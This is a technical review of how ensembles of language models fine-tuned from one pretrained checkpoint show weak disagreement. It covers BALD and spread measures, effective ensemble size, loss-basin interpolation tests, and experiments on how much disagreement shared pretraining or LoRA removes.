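# Weak diversity in ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained model

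## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that all receive the same input so that a user can average or compare their predictions. Averaging tends to improve accuracy, and comparing can reveal errors. If a question has one right answer and two members answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong, and the user can pass the question to a person or collect more training data of that kind. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because five copies of the same model agree on everything, including their mistakes. How strong this evidence is depends on how the members came to differ.

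### Where the differences come from

Developers build most language models in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) and trains the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset for a particular job, such as answering exam questions. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at a given point in training. Even when fine-tuning adjusts every weight, it often takes orders of magnitude less time than pretraining, as Balabanov and Linander note in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024). Developers therefore commonly fine-tune many models from one pretrained checkpoint.

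A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with identical data and code but different seeds end with different weights. Their predictions mostly agree on inputs that resemble the training data but can differ on other inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) builds a method on these differences, called the deep ensemble. The method trains several networks (five by default), each with its own random initial weights and data order, and averages their predicted probabilities. Every network sees the full training set. An older practice gives each network a random resample of the data, but this made results worse in the paper's experiments. A resample of N examples, drawn with replacement from the original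 N, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Few people can afford to pretrain a language model five times. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) instead copied the weights of one pretrained model into every member of an ensemble of reward models, which are fine-tuned on human preferences to score a language model's outputs. Only the final layer started with random weights, using a different seed for each member. They then fine-tuned the whole network, training each member on a random half or so of the comparisons.

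Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the differences further. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W, of size d × k, and trains only an added product BA, where B is d × q, A is q × k, and the rank q is far smaller than d or k. With q = 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Balabanov and Linander used LoRA to build their ensemble from the language model Mistral-7b. The members share W, and each has its own A and B.

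The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained checkpoint and differ only in fine-tuning. In a pretrain ensemble, each member is pretrained separately with its own seed.

### Ignorance and chance

A model's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Gleave and Irving define aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that comes from irreducible randomness in the process that produces the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Balabanov and Linander illustrate the difference with sentence openings. After "The color of the sky is", a good model spreads its probability over several colours, and no further training would settle which one comes next. After "Large language models are", a model whose training text predates the term can only guess, and training on newer text would help.

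Their remaining example, "The square root of 123456789 equals", is harder to classify. Balabanov and Linander call the uncertainty here aleatoric because the architecture may be unable to produce the answer however long it trains. But the answer is fixed and a better model would give it, so the uncertainty is epistemic under a wider definition, which covers whatever more data *or a better model* could remove. The wider definition is more useful for finding errors, since a user cares little whether a wrong square root is due to the data or the architecture. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that when the class of models is too restricted for the problem, a typical ensemble counts the resulting error as aleatoric, and that this mismatch with the wider definition vanishes once the models are expressive enough.

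Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on which data one can collect. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two kinds of input. All the training data come from the first kind, where the labels are coin flips. For the second kind, the label equals a hidden bit that is independent of those coin flips. More examples of the first kind never reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single example of the second removes it entirely. Similarly, in fine-tuning, more examples from the same task may leave a gap in the pretraining data unfilled.

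### A score for disagreement

The most common score for disagreement comes from active learning, the practice of choosing which examples to pay someone to label. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced it under the name Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. For an ensemble of M members, where member i gives answer y the probability $p_i(y)$, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

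$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Entropy H measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. With two possible answers, at probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when the prediction is certain and reaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), when the split is even. BALD is high when the members' average prediction is uncertain but the members themselves are confident, which happens only if they confidently predict different answers.

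Take a question with two possible answers and an ensemble of five members.

| Probability each member gives the wrong answer | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.573 | 0.325 | 0.248 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

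A three-to-two split gives a score of about 0.36 nats, and even a single dissenter gives 0.25. When all five members are undecided, BALD is zero but the entropy of the average is at its maximum, so a user who looks at both numbers still gets a warning. In the unanimous case at the top, the user gets no warning, because disagreement is zero and the average looks confident even though the answer is wrong. An ensemble is useful as an error detector only to the extent that such shared confident errors are rare.

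Houlsby and colleagues show that BALD equals the mutual information between the unknown answer and the model's parameters, which is how much a person would expect to learn about the right parameters from seeing the answer. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains the score in the same terms. The result holds for an average over every parameter setting that the data leave plausible, weighted by probability. An ensemble averages over a handful of trained networks instead, so the quality of the approximation depends on how well those networks represent the plausible settings.

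With pretrained models, the choice of which weights count as plausible becomes explicit. Balabanov and Linander's prior (the distribution over weights before any fine-tuning data arrive) is a bell curve centred on the pretrained weights, which they take as given wherever they came from. A score computed with this prior mainly measures uncertainty about where to move from the checkpoint, and includes little uncertainty about the checkpoint itself.

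### The part that disagreement cannot show

A split of the loss puts a number on what BALD misses. The loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, averaged over questions. No model could avoid all of it if the answers are partly random; call the unavoidable part E. The rest is reducible loss. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the reducible loss of the average member as a sum:

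$$\bar{L} - E = \left(\bar{L} - L_{\text{pool}}\right) + \left(L_{\text{pool}} - E\right)$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction. The identity holds because the pooled loss cancels. The difference $\bar{L} - L_{\text{pool}}$ is the spread, which is zero when all members make the same prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part is the reducible loss of the pooled prediction, $L_{\text{pool}} - E$, which contains the errors the members share.

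Suppose the correct answer to the question in the table is certain, so that E is zero. If all five members put 0.9 on the wrong answer, each has a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats, and so does their averaged prediction. The spread is zero, so it captures none of that loss. If three members put 0.9 on the wrong answer and two put 0.9 on the right one, their average loss is 1.424 nats. The averaged prediction gives the right answer 0.42 and has a loss of 0.868 nats, which leaves a spread of 0.556. Even when the members disagree this much, the spread can miss about 60% of their reducible loss.

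These figures use arithmetic pooling, the ordinary average of probabilities. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to one. In the three-to-two case, it gives a spread of 0.487 nats whether the majority is right or wrong, whereas the arithmetic spread drops to 0.440 if the majority is right. A user can therefore compute the geometric spread on a single question without knowing the answer. Measuring the invisible part requires correct answers, or at least a much stronger model as a stand-in for them.

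Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the geometric spread to BALD because the spread is directly tied to the loss. The two measures nearly coincide when the members' predictions lie close together, but they leave different remainders. The remainder after BALD is the average entropy of the members, which includes any ignorance that all the members share as well as chance.

Reading reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Otherwise, the reducible loss also includes error in the stated probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by recalibrating 45 checkpoints of publicly released models, and the loss improved by less than 0.34%. Calibrated models can still share confident errors. When a calibrated model gives answers 90% probability, one in ten is wrong, and five such models can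 all be wrong on the same tenth.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, classify the sources of error in a trained model. The model class may not contain the right function. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, and the finite size of the dataset may push every run in the same wrong direction. The trained model also depends on which data were sampled and on the random seed, and the inputs in use may differ from those in training. An ensemble whose members share one dataset and differ only in seed measures only the effect of the seed.

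They demonstrate the consequence with a deep ensemble on a one-dimensional regression problem. The true curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is simple with a lot of noise on the right. The networks failed to follow the curve on the left, all in much the same way, and the ensemble overestimated the noise there and underestimated the epistemic uncertainty. *DEUP* (2021) had already pointed out that when all the networks in a deep ensemble fail systematically, the variance between them does not capture the failure.

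*JUCAL* replies that expressive models make the problem disappear, but this addresses only part of it. Jiménez and colleagues accept that a large enough network can represent nearly any function. The bias from regularisation and finite data remains, because it affects which function training finds. In a finetune ensemble, the shared checkpoint may be another source of such bias, since every member inherits any errors from pretraining.

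Young criticises ensembles more radically, proving in two idealised settings that disagreement depends on the training procedure, not on epistemic uncertainty. In one, the members' predictions converge and disagreement falls to zero although real uncertainty remains. In the other, the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly and disagreement equals noise left over from the initial weights. A training setting determines the scale of this noise. Fine-tuning a language model matches neither setting closely, so the theorems do not predict how a fine-tuned ensemble will behave. But they give reason to doubt that a given amount of disagreement means the same thing under different training recipes.

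### How many members is an ensemble worth?

Another way to express what the members share is to ask how many independent models would do the same work. Suppose the errors of M members have equal variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\,\bigl(1 + (M-1)\,r\bigr)$$

because the sum behind the average contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, each of these rσ² on average. Independent errors would give σ² divided by the number of members. Setting the two equal yields the effective number of members:

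$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r}$$

The five members count as five when r = 0 and as one when r = 1. At r = 0.8 they count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more members hardly helps, because the count can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25.

Tumer and Ghosh derived the corresponding result for classifiers in *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*. Averaging N classifiers multiplies the added error (the error beyond that of the best possible classifier) by (1 + r(N − 1))/N. Their experiments show that a correlation near 0.8 is realistic. They trained small neural networks to recognise underwater objects from sonar signals, and two runs of the same type of network on the same input features had error correlations between 0.77 and 0.89. For the type with the highest correlation, averaging seven networks lowered the error rate only from 7.47% to 7.11%. Networks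 of that type trained on a different set of features had a higher individual error rate, 9.95%, but their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the first group (−0.06). Averaging seven networks drawn from both groups gave an error rate of 4.20%.

These networks shared no pretraining, but the same data and features were enough to correlate their errors. A high error correlation in a fine-tuned ensemble therefore doesn't prove that the shared checkpoint caused it. Testing that requires a comparison with members pretrained separately.

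The formula describes only variance. Tumer and Ghosh treat bias as a separate term, and if every classifier has the same bias, averaging leaves that term unchanged whatever the value of r. The formula also reduces the pattern of errors to one number. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) apply it to language models acting as judges, where ten judges with r = 0.21 count as about 3.5 independent ones. They warn that this figure does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. When mistakes concentrate in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

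The correlation must also be measured between errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five language models were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation r of about 0.52, but it infers r from how much the number of positive votes varies between software packages. Models also vote alike when they are all correct, so correlation between votes reflects shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes.

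### Answers in free text

The scores above require a fixed list of possible answers. Balabanov and Linander use only multiple-choice questions with single-token answers, which simplifies the analysis. In free text, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same content, so comparing strings would wrongly count them as a disagreement.

The usual remedy is to group answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. Each member generates several answers, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model typically judges. The share of a member's answers in each group then replaces the probabilities $p_i$ in the entropy formula. If four members always answer "Paris" in various wordings and the fifth always answers "Lyon", there are two groups and BALD is 0.50 nats. If all five answer "Lyon", BALD is zero, as it would be on a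 multiple-choice question. The grouping step can introduce errors, either by separating answers that differ only in wording, which creates false disagreement, or by merging answers that differ in a date or a name.

### The problem with a common starting point

Gleave and Irving's reward models gave poor estimates of their own uncertainty, and they suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, fine-tuning works because the result stays close to the pretrained weights, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have since found that shared training does reduce spread. Anyone who relies on a finetune ensemble to catch mistakes needs to know how much of the members' error goes undetected because they share a checkpoint, whether the remaining disagreement falls on the questions they get wrong,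 and whether any practical change to the training can reveal more of the shared error.

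## Do models fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in one loss basin?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members stay too close to their checkpoint, and this closeness can be described in terms of loss basins. A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A loss basin is a connected region of this space where the loss stays low. If fine-tuning never leaves the basin around the checkpoint, the members may all be variants of one solution.

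In most tests, models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end in the same loss basin, though there are exceptions among language models. Sharing a basin is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because models in the same basin can still make different mistakes. Mistakes can also mostly overlap between models in separate basins.

### The interpolation test

Nobody can map a space with billions of dimensions, so researchers examine the straight line between two trained models, A and B, with the same architecture. They build a mixed model in which each weight is a times A's weight plus 1 − a times B's, and measure its loss on test data without training it further. They repeat this for several values of a between 0 and 1, and compare each result with a straight line drawn between the losses of A and B. The barrier is the largest excess over that line:

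$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0 \le a \le 1}\Bigl[\,L\bigl(a\,\theta_A + (1-a)\,\theta_B\bigr) - \bigl(a\,L(\theta_A) + (1-a)\,L(\theta_B)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

If model A has a loss of 0.40 and model B a loss of 0.50, their average loss is 0.45. If averaging their weights gives a model with a loss of 0.95, the barrier between them is at least 0.50. Linear mode connectivity means the barrier is close to zero. The test uses straight lines because low-loss curves join almost any two trained networks, so finding a curve is only weak evidence that two models share a basin.

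Definitions of the barrier vary. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use the formula above. *BUMP* (2026) compares the highest loss on the line with the average of the two end losses. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, count a barrier only where the loss rises above that of the worse end. The three definitions agree when the end losses are equal. When the end losses differ, a mixed model's loss can be well above the straight line between them and still not count as a barrier under Yang and colleagues' definition.

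### Pretrained and random starting weights

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) ran the test on image classifiers in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*. They started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on three sets of pictures of everyday objects (photographs, clip art and quick sketches), with 50,000 training images each. On every dataset, they compared two fine-tuned runs with two trained from random weights.

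There was no barrier between the fine-tuned runs, and some models interpolated between them did slightly better than either endpoint. There was a clear barrier between the runs trained from random weights. The fine-tuned networks were also closer together in weight space. On clip art, the distance between them was 178, against 822 for the networks trained from scratch. However, distance alone does not explain the barrier. On chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and the networks trained from scratch still had a barrier between them.

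The barriers became only slightly smaller when both runs started from the *same* random weights, so the runs must also share some training to remove them. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated an experiment by Frankle and colleagues that shows this. One network trains up to a branching point, and then two copies of it train separately. The later the branching point, the lower the loss along the line between the finished copies, and the barrier disappears well before the shared part makes up most of the training. In a finetune ensemble, the members share all of pretraining.

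Models fine-tuned on different datasets can also stay in one basin. Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of a network fine-tuned on clip art and one fine-tuned on photographs, and found that accuracy rose in the middle.

### How an observation became a theorem

These results come from one architecture on four image datasets, but later papers state them more strongly. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) credits Neyshabur and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning one pretrained network "always leads to the same basin". Yang and colleagues restate the finding as a theorem about any pretrained model and use it to derive that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are linearly connected.

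Their proof uses the theorem to place both models in one basin. It then assumes almost what it sets out to prove, that the basin is approximately convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof doesn't limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights, so whether two particular runs share a basin must still be tested experimentally.

### Why averaging the weights works

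Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, make practical use of a shared basin. A developer fine-tunes several models from one checkpoint, averages their weights, and uses the result as a single model. Running it takes no more compute than running one member. If loss barriers separated the members, the averaged model could fall on one and perform badly.

A short derivation shows what the soup computes. Write the weights of member i as θ₀ + δᵢ, where θ₀ is the checkpoint and δᵢ is the change from fine-tuning. If the changes are small enough, the network's outputs f depend almost linearly on them:

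$$f(\theta_0 + \delta_i) \approx f(\theta_0) + J\,\delta_i$$

Here J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_0 + \delta_i) \approx f(\theta_0) + J\,\bar{\delta} \approx f(\theta_0 + \bar{\delta})$$

where δ̄ is the average change. The soup's output is therefore close to the average of the members' outputs. These outputs are logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, and averaging logits is the same as geometric pooling. A soup thus approximates a geometrically pooled ensemble, and the amount by which its loss falls below the members' average loss approximates their geometric spread.

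In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when they mixed the weights of two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, the mixed model's internal features were close to the same mixture of the two models' features at every layer they examined. They also found that, for sets of three models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different training settings, the accuracy of the averaged weights closely tracked the accuracy of the averaged logits.

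The standard classification loss is convex in the logits, so averaging the members' logits never gives a loss above the average of their losses. As long as the linear approximation holds, interpolation will therefore show no barrier, however much the members disagree. Their disagreement appears as a dip in the middle of the line. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports such a dip for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The runs learned to classify satellite images, each from a different sample of one example per class. Mixing two runs gave a test loss about 0.069 lower than the better run's, on average. Under the linear approximation, two runs with identical predictions would give a flat line.

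### The test on language models

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with T5-base, a small language model by current standards. Their two tasks were MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test. They evaluated 24 mixtures of weights along each line between two fine-tuned models and averaged the results over three repetitions.

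When training adjusted all the weights, performance held up along the line between two runs' weights. This was true whether the runs saw the examples in different orders, started with different random noise on the pretrained weights, or trained on separate halves of the MNLI examples. Giving each ensemble member its own random half of the data, as Gleave and Irving did, therefore need not move the members into different basins.

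Qin and colleagues also trained adapters, small modules inserted into a frozen network, with 2.38% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Performance dropped significantly between the weights of two runs whose adapters started from different random weights. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA 1.5, where a projector turns image features into input for a language model. Projectors that started from the same random weights stayed connected even when trained on different data, while those that started from different weights did not, even when trained on the same data.

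Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own small trainable matrices, A and B, but a loss barrier can appear between two sets of these matrices even when the models are identical. Reversing the sign of every number in both A and B leaves the product BA, and so the model, unchanged, but the midpoint between the original and reversed matrices is zero, which erases the fine-tuning. Interpolating between the products BA instead gives a meaningful test.

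### Fine-tuned classifiers in separate basins

Juneja and colleagues found barriers after full fine-tuning. They studied 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned on MNLI for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). The copies differed only in their seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. Juneja and colleagues measured the barriers between pairs on ordinary MNLI questions and used them to sort the models into two clusters, with low barriers inside each and high barriers between them. The smaller cluster had 12 models.

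They then tested the models on HANS, a set of trick questions. Some questions pair sentences that use the same words, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that relies on shared words answers wrongly.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions | 84.4% (standard deviation 0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
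| Accuracy on shared-word trick questions | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |

The clusters performed almost equally well on their training task but had learned different shortcuts. The smaller cluster mostly ignored word order. The larger cluster was more sensitive to grammar but made errors when the first sentence contained the second as a clause without implying it. For example, "If the rain stopped, the game continued" contains "the rain stopped" but does not imply it. Models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on these questions.

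An ensemble with members from both clusters could therefore reveal some of each cluster's mistakes. But five models drawn at random from the 100 all come from the larger cluster about 52% of the time. The average model in either cluster also gets most of the shared-word questions wrong, so even in a mixed ensemble, models from both clusters probably share many of these mistakes.

Barriers and clusters depended on the checkpoint and the training recipe. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on the shared-word questions. With BERT, training the final layer alone before the rest of the network sharply reduced the barriers. Juneja and colleagues note that this recipe makes the models more alike, so an ensemble has less to gain. They found clusters again in 100 models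 fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Among 48 models fine-tuned to judge whether sentences were grammatical, all the substantial barriers involved a single outlier, which generalised to new kinds of sentences better than the other 47.

Qin and colleagues saw no such split in T5, but they could easily have missed one with three repetitions. With clusters of 88 and 12 models, a random pair comes from different clusters 21% of the time, so about half of experiments with three random pairs would show no barrier.

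To make networks learn different shortcuts, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to each image in a standard dataset, in a position that indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and networks trained without it ignored it. Curved low-loss paths joined the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not. Lubana and colleagues argue that if two models lack a straight low-loss path, even after allowing for symmetries of the architecture, they must rely on different features of the input. Two models joined by such a path may still rely on different features.

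Their results also suggest one way a shared checkpoint could produce shared errors. Fine-tuning often leaves a network connected to its pretrained version. If the pretrained network relies on a misleading cue, fine-tuning on data without the cue may not remove that reliance, and every ensemble member could inherit it.

### Larger generative models

For larger models, researchers have mostly compared different kinds of post-training, the training that follows pretraining, rather than many seeds. Yang and colleagues mixed the weights of two versions of the language model Qwen3-4B: Instruct, which answers briefly, and Thinking, which reasons at length first. Instruct averaged 78.4% on five mathematics benchmarks and Thinking averaged 88.2%. Mixtures with 30%, 50% and 70% Thinking weights scored 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9%.

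Accuracy changed less smoothly along the line between two models with 7 billion weights each. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, the two models scored 20.0% and 43.3%, and an equal mixture of their weights scored 20.0%. The mixture's score is 11.7 points below the average of the two models' scores but no worse than the weaker model's, so whether this counts as a barrier depends on the definition. The contest has only 30 problems, so chance may explain part of the shortfall.

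*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared two training methods that change the weights in very different ways. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, follows gradients, while evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Average accuracy did not drop significantly at any of three points between the weights of the resulting language models.

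These tests measured accuracy, which can stay constant while the probabilities behind it change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores did not change up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed beyond it. But on benchmarks based on likelihood, the landscape was smooth instead of flat. Inside the flat region, the wording of the answers often changed while the final answer remained correct. BALD and the spread both depend on probabilities, so two models can lie in the same flat region and still disagree by these measures.

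Chen and colleagues also found that moving a model's weights a short distance in the worst direction destroys all of its abilities. This weakens another argument by Yang and colleagues, who take the cosine similarity of the Instruct and Thinking weights (above 0.99) as proof that they share a basin. Weights this similar probably share a basin, but confirming it requires the interpolation test.

### Barriers between identical models

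Two models can behave identically even when a loss barrier separates them. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. Swapping the neurons leaves every output unchanged but changes each neuron's incoming weight from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1. Halfway between the original and swapped networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and the barrier is high.

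Separately trained networks may learn similar neurons in a different order. *BUMP* describes how Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to match another's, which removed the loss barrier between them. Transformers have further symmetries of this kind, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that accounting for them can reduce or remove the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies such alignments to independently trained language models.

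This objection applies less to full fine-tuning, because the members inherit the same neuron order from the checkpoint. Juneja and colleagues searched for a better match between the neurons of their BERT models, but their method left the order unchanged. The method could have missed a match, but the models' different shortcuts also suggest that these barriers are real.

### Disagreement within a basin

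The BERT models in the larger cluster were linearly connected and had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary questions, but their accuracy on the shared-word questions had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The interpolation test averages the loss over ordinary test data, so it cannot detect differences that appear only on unusual inputs.

Models can also differ on the test data itself. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) interpolated between versions of a small decision-making model that were fine-tuned from the same weights on the same data with different seeds. One pair had no measurable barrier in general accuracy. Between another pair, decisions changed gradually. The midpoint differed from the two ends on 4.2% and 4.7% of decisions, and the ends differed from each other on 8.3%.

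Measuring how much a shared basin reduces disagreement requires comparing the mistakes of connected and disconnected pairs, which Neyshabur and colleagues counted. On clip art, the accuracies they report imply roughly 14,600 test images, which is enough information to calculate the correlation between each pair's errors.

| Pair of networks | Barrier | Images both got wrong | Images only one got wrong | Error correlation |
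|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from one checkpoint | None | 3,165 | 1,203 | 0.79 |
| Trained from random weights | Clear | 5,359 | 1,631 | 0.77 |

Each pair counts as about 1.1 independent networks under the formula for the effective number of members, so separate basins added almost no independence here. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the networks trained from scratch were much less accurate (58% against 74%) and so made more mistakes that could overlap.

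On the chest X-rays, the accuracies were closer and sharing a basin made more of a difference. For each of the five diseases, the fine-tuned pair had 16% to 32% fewer images that only one network got wrong than the pair trained from scratch did. Because the networks trained from scratch had no pretraining, these figures do not show how much a pretrain ensemble would gain. Each figure also comes from a single pair of runs.

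## How much disagreement is lost when members share pretraining?

To measure how much disagreement a shared checkpoint removes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in how much of their training they had in common. Pairs that shared the first five-eighths of their training kept only 25% to 38% of the spread between two independent runs, and pairs of LoRA members kept 9% to 18%.

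### Splitting one training run

The models are transformers that predict educational web text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They come in six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters. Each model trains on 200 bytes of text per parameter, or about 10 billion bytes for the 50-million-parameter model.

At each size, one parent model trained from start to finish, and copies branched off after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of text per parameter. Each copy started with the parent's weights and the state of its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), then trained all of its weights on the remaining text in a different order. A control model started from different random weights and trained on all the text in a different order. R, the share of spread that survives, is the spread between parent and branch divided by the spread between parent and control.

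| Branching point (bytes per parameter) | Shared part of training | Spread lost, measured | Spread lost, fitted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5–10% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12–17% | 17% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 30–34% | 34% |
| 125 | 62.5% | 62–75% | 70% |

The measured ranges cover the five larger sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left the smallest out of the fit because its earliest branch had slightly *more* spread than the control. With b as the branching point and T as the full length of training, the fitted law is

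$$1 - R \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

If the members split halfway through training, b/T is 0.5 and the loss of disagreement is 0.857 × 0.5^0.445, or 63%. If they split with a tenth of training left, the loss is 82%.

The exponent is close to one half, so the amount of disagreement lost grows roughly with the square root of the shared fraction of training. Early training therefore matters most. Sharing the first eighth of the run removes about a third of the disagreement, and doubling the shared fraction multiplies the amount lost by only about 1.4.

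Different initial weights or a different data order is nearly enough by itself to produce the full spread between models, provided the difference begins close to the start of training. When two models already had different initial weights, also changing the data order raised the spread by only about 4% on average. Pairs that shared their initial weights and the first 0.5% of training still kept 90% to 95% of the spread.

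The final weights were more similar when the branching point was later, with the correlation between parent and branch rising from 0.37–0.58 for the earliest branches to 0.94–0.97 for the latest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test for loss barriers, so these results do not show whether the spread falls suddenly when two models begin to share a basin.

### Where the law fails

When b/T is 1, the members have shared all their training and are the same model, so the loss of spread must be 100%, but the law gives only 85.7%. The law must therefore underestimate the loss somewhere between 0.625, the latest branching point in the experiment, and 1. The 82% figure is for a split at 0.9, which is in this untested range.

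The law is also unreliable for finetune ensembles. If fine-tuning adds 1% to the length of training, the shared fraction of training, b/T, is about 0.99 and the law gives a loss of 85%, almost the same as its incorrect value for identical models. This suggests that a finetune ensemble loses most of its spread, but the law is too inaccurate here to show whether a tenth or a thousandth remains.

The evidence for the law is also weaker than 20 independent data points would be, because each size has only one parent and one control. A control with unusually high or low spread would shift all four ratios at that size. Checks at shorter training lengths indicated that b and T each have an effect beyond that of their ratio.

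At the latest branching point, the share of disagreement kept also rose with model size, from 25% at 2.7 million parameters to 38% at 170 million. If this trend continued, large language models would lose less disagreement than the table suggests, but the trend is based on only one pair per size.

### LoRA pairs

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then froze each parent after training it on 125 bytes of text per parameter, and trained two LoRA members on the remaining text. They tried three ranks: 8, one-eighth of the network's width, and half its width. The table shows the LoRA pair's spread as a share of the independent pair's at three of the five network sizes.

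| Parameters | All weights trained | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, one-eighth of width | LoRA, half of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 24.7% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 21 million | 30.7% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| 170 million | 38.3% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% |

LoRA reduced the spread a further two- to fourfold compared with training all the weights from the same checkpoint. Even the highest rank kept less than half of the spread between parent and full-weight branch. Higher ranks preserved more spread in the larger models but not in the smallest. Low rank may not be the only cause, because the LoRA runs also used a fresh optimiser with its own learning rate, while the full-weight branches continued with the parent's.

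The LoRA members disagreed less than the full-weight branches, even though they made more errors. At every size and rank, the pooled prediction of two LoRA members had a higher loss than a single full-weight branch, so having less left to learn does not explain their higher agreement.

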